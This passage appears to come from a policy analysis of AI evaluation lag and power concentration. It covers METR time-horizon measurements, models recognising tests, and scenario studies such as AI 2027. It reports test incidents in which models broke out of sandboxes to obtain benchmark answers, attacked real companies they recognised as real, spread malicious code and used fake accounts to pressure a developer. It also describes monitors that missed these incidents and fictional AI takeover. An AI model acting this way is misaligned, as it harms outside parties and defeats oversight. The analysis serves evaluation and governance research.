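| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | Date the risk report covers | 97 | 1.74-fold |
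| METR's review on automated R&D | Date the risk report covers | 113 | 1.90-fold |

The model under test doesn't change while evaluators work on it. The growth is in newer models, and the delay would do little harm if nobody used those until evaluators had caught up. A doubled time horizon also doesn't make a model twice as dangerous. But if evaluators think danger begins at a particular time horizon, they can use the table to decide how early to raise the alarm. To cover a delay of 113 days, they would have to raise it when models reached 53 per cent of that horizon, or 72 per cent if development went at half the pace.

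Keeping up with new models also requires enough evaluators. If a new model arrives every month and each evaluation takes three months, three teams have to work in parallel. In general, the number of teams must be at least the number of new models per month multiplied by the months each evaluation takes. Two teams would finish two models a quarter while three arrived, so after a year they would have a backlog of four models, which would take them six months to clear. If a new model arrived only every two months, two teams would be enough. Training models less often therefore shortens the queue, unlike delaying their release.

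METR has a backlog of models to evaluate. It added six models to its page between 4 February and 8 May 2026, about two a month. In August the page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR gives limited capacity as one reason for such gaps and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

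Harder tests are slow to build because METR measures difficulty in human working time, and people have to do the work. The people METR hires are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length t of the task, or relies on an estimate if it has no reliable times. It then fits a curve for the model's probability of success:

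p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.

A run on a task gives the most information about h when the model has an even chance of success. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.02 when the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at that rate on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, so those tasks contributed almost nothing to the estimate, which depended on the few very long tasks.

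Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which amounts to more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile. Within weeks, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already close to 15 hours.

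Adding longer tasks is an obvious but expensive remedy. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists, and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons double every four months, models would go from a 12-hour horizon to passing half of these new tasks in less than six months. At half that pace, the tasks would stay useful for about eleven months.

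On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

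Critics have questioned several parts of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The arithmetic above depends only on the doubling time, so it is fairly robust to these problems. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

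A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time beyond 30 minutes thus means faster underlying progress than the same doubling time below 30 minutes.

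The more serious doubt is whether extrapolated time horizons hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, evaluators have more time than the extrapolations imply before AI can run a research project without help. The finding is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked and models have already broken into real systems.

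### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test can make the result worthless without any mistake by the evaluators. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b its rate when it takes the situation for real. Evaluators then measure

qa + (1 − q)b

As an illustration, suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tests it recognises and 30 per cent of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 17.5 per cent. If the next model has the same two rates but recognises 90 per cent of its tests, they measure 7.5 per cent. This looks like a large improvement, although the two models behave the same outside tests.

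XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

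Anthropic's own experiments show why it is hard to predict a model's real-world behaviour from tests. Anthropic gave several models a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In a simulated copy of a real Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, in which case the test overstates the danger. But they might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, and then the same disposition would harm real people.

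How often a model mentions being tested is also an unreliable sign of whether it believes it is being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the incident, editing the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model then acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to take them for signs of a real system. The model's statements about being in a simulation may therefore have been as much an excuse as a belief. Anthropic also cites evaluations in which models did not write down everything that influenced them, reported in the Mythos 5 system card, the document that accompanies the model's release.

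Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method depends on the written reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of what drives the model's behaviour, and the Mythos 5 experiments weaken that assumption.

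### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk report

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the company didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

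The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the text or veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The November review drew on much more non-public data, which METR obtained alongside its study of research speed inside Anthropic. METR agreed in that review that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If so, outsiders learned of the warning almost four months after the date in question.

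METR had already disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's February report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

The October review's favourable opinion rested mainly on Anthropic's models being too weak to do great harm. That reasoning is especially sensitive to delay because it weakens with every improvement in capability, whereas strong safeguards might still protect people when the next model arrives. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown about 1.7-fold between 15 July and the date of the review. The opinion applied to older models, and capability was the quality most likely to have changed in Anthropic's current ones.

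### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies discovered that their models had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), the models were trying to get the solutions to the benchmark they were taking. Painter (2026) discussed the case on behalf of METR in testimony to the US Senate in September.

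Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day. A fourth came to light in August. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and should find a hidden piece of data. An evaluation partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left internet access open.

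| Model | What it did | What happened when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems | It reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated |
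| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Separately, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had acted beyond the limits of its tests in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

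Discovery was slow. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April and went unnoticed until late July. None of the organisations Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching the runs closely enough.

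Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the disclosures as a question about how laboratories secure their test environments. Misconfiguration explains how the Claude models reached the internet in Anthropic's own cases, but it doesn't explain the other cases. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment on their own, and AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, a practice it has since ended. Internet access also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued to attack a company it recognised as real.

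Anthropic had no warning because its pre-release checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. More runs of the old tests would not have filled that gap. Two runs of the right test would have had a 96 per cent chance of catching Mythos 5, if its later rate of 80 per cent is a fair guide.

Evidence that haste caused the incidents is thinner. Anthropic's July account attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, internet access that neither side had properly checked, and too little review of logs, and doesn't mention a release deadline. Companies in a hurry tend to skip checks like these, but network settings can be wrong even without time pressure. An extra month before release would have prevented the incidents only if someone had used some of it to check the connection. Anthropic's *Improving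 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the fixes, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside partners, which a company could adopt without slowing its research.

### Whether more time would help

The incidents include a case where extra time changed the conclusion, though they also support the objection that slowing down achieves nothing if evaluators spend the time on inadequate tests. On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It took some comfort that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped once it identified the target as real. By September, Anthropic's researchers had reread the models' reasoning, rerun the models from different points and examined their internal activity. They now saw biased reasoning and recklessness. The internal model went on attacking in most of the reruns,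 so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

The methods existed in July, and researchers needed the following weeks to apply them. METR's independent investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. A few weeks help much less with a question that nobody yet knows how to test, such as whether a model behaves the same when it is sure that no one is testing it. Anthropic describes building alignment tests that represent a model's behaviour in use as an open research problem, and gives this as one reason for supporting pacing. A slowdown leaves more time for that research, though it can't guarantee success.

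Some think AI can close the gap by making evaluation faster, and it already does work that people could not. After the fourth incident, Anthropic automatically searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review those 9.2 million. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

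AI reviewers also miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier AI-run search missed the transcripts containing the Opus 4.6 case. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

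The time automation can save is also limited. In METR's process, the runs take about one day out of one or two weeks, so making them instant would save only that day. Larger savings would have to come from setting up the model, repairing tasks and judging doubtful runs. If AI cut the time for that work to a quarter in a two-week evaluation, the total would fall from 14 days to a little over four. Designing good new tests is harder still, and METR's researchers found nothing useful in the models' attempts at it.

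Faster evaluation shortens the lag only if it gains more from AI than capability research does. If AI makes research k times as fast and evaluation m times as fast, the growth during an evaluation becomes

2^(Tk/(Dm))

With T = 2 and D = 4, growth is 1.41-fold when k and m are equal. If AI doubles the speed of research but doesn't speed up evaluation, growth is twofold. METR found that models do better at work a computer can check than at work needing judgment. This suggests that k may rise first, because much of AI research is programming, while designing an evaluation and interpreting its results depend more on judgment. A developer can lower k and raise m by moving compute and staff from capability research to evaluation.

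## How a slowdown or a race could concentrate power: scenario studies

No company or government has yet used AI to put itself beyond everyone else's control, so this risk, unlike late testing, has no incidents to study. Most of the evidence comes from scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how events might unfold. Slowing down could concentrate power in at least five ways and racing in at least three. Each would work only if whoever controls the most capable AI can turn it into power over other people.

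### From control of AI to power over people

Seizing power has usually required many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep ministries running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so a coup would no longer depend on their cooperation. Leaders could fill an institution with AI systems loyal only to them, or someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model. A small group might also have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

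*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project about a fictional company, OpenBrain, describes how someone could use an official position to gain secret control. If a model's rules require it to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly obedient too. This would probably be legal. A politician with exclusive access might not need soldiers, because the AI could give better advice on alliances and campaigns than any opponent could get.

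A developer that can train a model to obey one person can probably train it to obey the law instead, but some of the people who would have to insist on this could gain from not doing so. Hidden loyalties are also hard to detect when models can tell they are being tested, so a developer that skimps on testing may miss a plot by its own staff as well as the risk of an accident. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argues that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to control it. A human coup could therefore make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

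### Keeping the best models inside the company

A release delay meant to protect the public can leave a developer as the only user of its best model. The developer then uses that model to build a better one, while everyone else judges the company by an older product. In months of ordinary progress, the gap between insiders and the public is roughly the time from a model's first internal use to its release, multiplied by the developer's speed relative to the ordinary pace. With a three-month delay, the gap is three months at the ordinary pace and 15 months at five times that pace. A longer delay widens the gap unless development slows enough to offset it.

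In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making AI progress at about five times the usual pace by June 2027. It runs 250,000 copies of an unreleased model, Agent-3, on 6 per cent of its compute, and they make its algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual. Overall progress speeds up less because half of it normally comes from adding compute, which continues at the usual rate. OpenBrain had agreed to show models to the UK's AISI before deployment, but it counts only external use as deployment, so AISI knows nothing about Agent-3.

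Actual law has a similar loophole. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and most duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) call internally deployed systems the least transparent to AI researchers. They also acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use these systems, and consider this a governance problem in itself.

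Competition discourages companies from keeping models secret, since they earn nothing from a model they don't sell or use. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, after trailing companies bring out systems close to the one it had in January. A release delay that binds every company would remove this pressure to release. The pressure would also weaken if a model became more valuable for doing research than as a product. A delay may still be justified, because external evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before release, and one finds that a modified version can guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon.

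### Rules that freeze the ranking

Limits on development can protect whoever is ahead when the limits take effect, partly because complying has fixed costs. If audits and secure facilities cost 20 million dollars a year, they take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, but half the revenue of a newcomer that earns 40 million.

Whether a limit on compute favours the leader also depends on its form. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 20. Letting each add 10 per cent a year preserves the larger company's fivefold lead, while a ceiling of 100 units for everyone lets the smaller company catch up. A ceiling therefore hurts the leader relative to existing rivals, although all existing companies gain if newcomers struggle to get permits. Leaders may also have more say in which rule a government adopts. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies demand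 immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support.

Newcomers can start from open-weight models, so banning these would make it even harder to enter the field. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan published as a scenario in July 2026, includes such a ban. It describes a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040. The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that open weights let a mid-sized company run a model on servers it controls. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, also treats open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power, but only if society has strong defences against misuse.

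Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied to the essay that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. The plan also helps newcomers by letting rivals copy the leader's methods, though they would still have to pay for the compute. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### One body in charge of compute and permits

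Enforcing a limit on compute requires a body that knows where the chips are, checks what they are doing and can turn them off. That body could also decide who gets to use advanced AI, and might use that power to help allies or punish opponents. The AI researcher Belrose (2023) thought a global pause unlikely and argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny too much.

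*AI 2040* avoids a single enforcer by giving the United States and China each the ability to destroy the other's compute, though a country that did so would lose its own. The critical essay argues that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes before a country takes that step. In the scenario, countries prohibit a training method if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The essay also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival had started a dangerous AI project. Either country might also threaten the other's chips over something unrelated to AI.

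One participant in the discussion thinks that nearly every plan to spread power has a very similar version in which the people who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always choose that version. Kokotajlo answers that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is far less bad than a single dictator. The objection also applies to armies, courts and central banks, many of which have not seized power. These institutions depend on people who can see what they do and refuse to cooperate. An AI regulator would face the same limits until AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.

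### The debate over a single Western project

A government could go further and merge all frontier development into one project. It might do this to win a race, or to enforce a slowdown, since one project is easier to restrain than several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

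A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. The combined project could spend more on protecting its model weights, and by pooling the companies' compute it might get further ahead of China. A bigger lead could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Forethought doubts that merging the Western projects would bring all these benefits. China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the model weights, and bureaucracy could slow the Western project down. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to pause. Regulation could reduce racing without a merger, and competing companies sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems or by trying to look more responsible.

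A single AI project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems widely. It would also work more closely with the US government than separate companies would. A President can't be as involved in many companies as in one project, which gives each company some independence.

Rules could reduce the damage, for example by letting many companies sell access to the project's models or by restricting its political lobbying. Forethought considers such rules weaker than real competition, because a monopoly that got them changed could keep its best product from customers without losing them to competitors. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

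Supporters of centralisation also argue that each additional project adds to the risk that someone builds a system nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 10 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 41 per cent. But projects that use similar methods tend to fail together, so the difference in risk between five projects and one would be smaller. And if there were only one project and it failed, no equally capable developer could contain the damage.

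A project shared between governments might avoid some of these problems, since no one country would own the result. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that possibility, but Forethought describes the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this research.

### Careful developers falling behind

Careless developers gain ground if only careful ones slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, notes that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and that governments there would invest to get ahead.

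A rival that only catches up with the leader does not concentrate power further, because there are then two strong developers instead of one. The danger is greater if the rival overtakes the leader and keeps extending its lead, particularly if no court, parliament or electorate can restrain it. A careless leader may also lose control of its system, in which case power passes to the AI.

In the slowdown scenario of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain starts two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a model that is safer but less capable than its September model, and by December the two companies are level.

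Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because they have less to copy. DeepCent built its early work on weights it stole from OpenBrain, and Belrose assumes that AI in countries without a pause would advance somewhat more slowly. A careful developer can then wait longer, but Belrose points out that progress elsewhere still sets a deadline for ending the pause.

### A jump when the pause ends

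Belrose also warned of a hardware overhang. Most proposals at the time would have stopped the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing performance a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued during a pause of t years, the same money would afterwards buy more performance by a factor of

2^(t/2.5)

That is 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, so capabilities might jump instead of rising gradually.

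For a one-year pause, the factor is only 1.32. But companies might also buy more chips and think of better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to try at full scale. If both the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms doubled in that year, the combined factor would be 1.32 × 2 × 2, or about 5.3.

In principle, every developer gets the same jump in progress after a pause, so the jump concentrates power only if some developers have far more chips or restart earlier. Suppose developers have a backlog worth 12 months of ordinary progress and work through it in two months, on top of their normal progress. During those two months they advance at seven times the ordinary pace, so a developer that restarts two weeks early gains a lead of about 3.5 months of ordinary progress. The others catch up as they finish their backlogs, unless the early starter has already used its lead to speed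 up its own research.

A government could lift the limits gradually, but Belrose thought a rapid or haphazard end was more likely once the pause became a political fight. The government could also extend the pause to chips, but Belrose considered this much harder politically because so many other products use them. A long pause would reduce demand for AI chips, so fewer might pile up than the past trend suggests. The kind of pacing Amodei proposes, which slows training without halting it, would also leave a smaller backlog.

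### A small lead that becomes decisive

Racing can concentrate power even if no government interferes. The gap formula shows that a leader whose AI speeds up research first can pull away from a rival only slightly behind. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain's algorithms improving 25 times as fast as usual in August 2027, and DeepCent's ten times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress and the other half continues at its ordinary rate, OpenBrain progresses about 13 times as fast as usual overall and DeepCent about 5.5 times. The capability gap therefore grows by 7.5 months of ordinary progress every month, although DeepCent is only two months behind in time. DeepCent is slower mainly because it has half as much compute.

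In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for such a gap to give its owner military dominance. AI would have to increase military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The paper examines what follows from the premises of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and does not argue that these conditions will be met.

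If a state expected a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Racing for a monopoly on superintelligence might therefore cause a war before anyone gained the monopoly.

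Research could also speed up less than a simple feedback loop suggests. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its next model, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Algorithmic progress becomes only about 50 times as fast, because a shortage of compute limits experiments. Belrose similarly expected returns on compute to diminish. If they diminish fast enough, a follower can reach the leader's speed and the gap stops growing. But to concentrate power, a group already in high office might need only a few months with far better hacking tools, rather than a lasting lead in everything.

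### Costs that drive competitors out

Racing raises the price of staying at the frontier. Suppose the cost of developing a frontier model triples every year while a company's budget only doubles. In less than three years, a company that can afford three such models today will no longer be able to afford one. If slower development meant that the cost only doubled each year, the company could stay at the frontier.

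Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence to take so many resources to build that only states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories could do it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the trailing American companies realise in July 2027 that they are becoming less competitive.

But competition also makes AI cheaper for customers. Forethought thinks competition gives companies a very strong reason to sell better products to more people for less money, and in *AI 2027* Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-3. A race can thus give more people good AI while fewer companies can afford to build the best. This is tolerable if second-best AI can compete with the best or defend against it, but less so if the leader's advantage in capability keeps growing.

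### Governments taking over under pressure

Governments that believe AI will determine who dominates whom are unlikely to leave it to private companies. In *AI 2027*, the government takes control in stages. It requires security clearances for OpenBrain's staff. Employees with suspect political views are sidelined or fired, and so are those who sympathise with AI safety, in case they talk to the press. Later the government wiretaps employees and puts officials on a joint oversight committee. It also plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain.

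Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. AI that could overpower foreign armies would give its controllers enormous power at home too. Haste and secrecy would make this worse by leaving the public without a say. In their view, democracy could be undermined without anyone planning a coup, because power would already be in too few hands for ordinary checks and balances to work.

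One argument for government control is that an elected government is more accountable than a chief executive. This is fair as long as courts, parliament and the press can see what the project does. In the scenario they mostly can't, and when an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President says it would be too slow.

A reader's comment on *AI 2040* raises the same possibility for a slowdown. The reader doubts that the United States could make a deal with China over superintelligence and still leave the technology in private hands. If leaders thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal, they would want to own it, and voters who dislike AI companies might welcome a government takeover. Fear of AI could lead to a takeover even without rivalry, though rivalry makes one more likely.

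### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The endings of *AI 2027* combine most of these processes. In October 2027, the oversight committee has evidence that Agent-4 may be working against the company, but no proof. DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. People come to trust this successor because it seems harmless and makes them rich. American and Chinese AI systems fuel an arms race and then propose a peace treaty, under which both countries hand control to a jointly designed AI. The treaty is really a bargain between the AI systems. It leaves all power with the joint AI rather than with any human, and in 2030 that AI kills almost everyone.

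In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and go back to a model whose written reasoning they can follow. To protect the lead, the President merges five trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Executives and officials jointly govern the merged project. The AI stays under human control, so the committee ends up with more power than any elected body. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives that power back.

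The slowdown ending is less definite than Rodriguez and Cox suggest when they describe the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Committee members who want to share power could alert the press or Congress, and a divided committee could not use its AI for one side. But members could also remove their opponents and keep control indefinitely.

The slowdown ending is weak evidence that slowing down concentrates power, because it contains very little slowing down. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. The government merges the companies because it fears losing to China and has rejected a mutual slowdown. That reason would have been much weaker if both countries had slowed down under a verifiable agreement. The concentration of power in this story therefore comes mainly from the continuing race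 with China.

### Secrecy, speed and law

Different conditions make each process dangerous.

| How power becomes concentrated | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Developers keep their best models to themselves | Secrecy, helped by laws that apply only at release |
| Rules freeze the ranking | Law: how it sets limits and issues permits |
| One body controls compute, or one project replaces several | Law, especially emergency powers with few checks |
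| Careless rivals overtake careful developers | Speed of the developers that no agreement binds |
| Capabilities jump after a pause | Speed of the restart, and law if it omits chips or ends abruptly |
| A small lead becomes decisive | Speed of AI-driven research; secrecy makes copying harder |
| Rising costs drive competitors out | Speed at which costs grow |
| A government takes over | Law and secrecy, with rivalry as the motive |

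Slower development can help against a runaway lead or rising costs, but not against a regulator that abuses its powers. More openness makes it harder for companies to hide their best models, but it doesn't help a competitor that can't afford the compute, and it can help a careless rival catch up.

### Why scenarios are not probabilities

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. The outcome may be much more likely than that, because other sequences can also lead to it. If power could become concentrated in eight independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, there would be a 34 per cent chance of at least one happening. These numbers are only illustrations, and the processes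 described above are not independent, because all of them become less dangerous if AI never replaces much human cooperation.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates for superintelligence considerably. *AI 2027* puts it at the end of 2027, though its authors' median forecasts were already somewhat later when they published it. In an update at the end of December 2025, they expected it around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *AI 2040*, published six months later, puts it in 2030 if governments do not act. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. This success supports its account of the technology more than its account of politics, because the performance of coding agents is little evidence of whether a president would merge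 five companies or a committee would give up power.

AI 2027 compares forecasting the behaviour of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its two branches were chosen after many others were explored. CFG's set of scenarios has ten endings and combines fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development, so it does not assume that fast progress always concentrates power or that slow progress always spreads it.

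Scenarios are more useful for testing plans. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes *AI 2040* as an example of "scenario scrutiny", meaning writing out in detail how a policy might work in practice. Such a test gave a good result when critics asked who would settle disputes between Washington and Beijing, because they found a gap in the plan that exists however likely either government is to adopt it.

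## How far ahead the leading developers are

The scenarios depend on quantities that people can already measure at least roughly: how far a developer's private models are ahead of its public ones, how much AI speeds up its research, how soon followers catch up, and how much of the world's compute and money it has. In late 2026, followers were months behind on public tests, but each month of that gap represented more progress than it used to.

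### Unreleased and restricted models

Anyone can test a public model, but outsiders need a company's own figures to judge its unreleased models. Pretraining loss gives an early hint. Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, companies rarely share it, and it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

Capability scores are more informative, and Anthropic's look different once they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and a single jump no longer explains the data. Faster progress shows up late in public scores because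 they leave out the newest models.

At 1.9 times the ordinary pace, staff who use a model for two months before its release are 3.8 months of ordinary progress ahead of the public. If they use it for six months before release, they are more than 11 months ahead.

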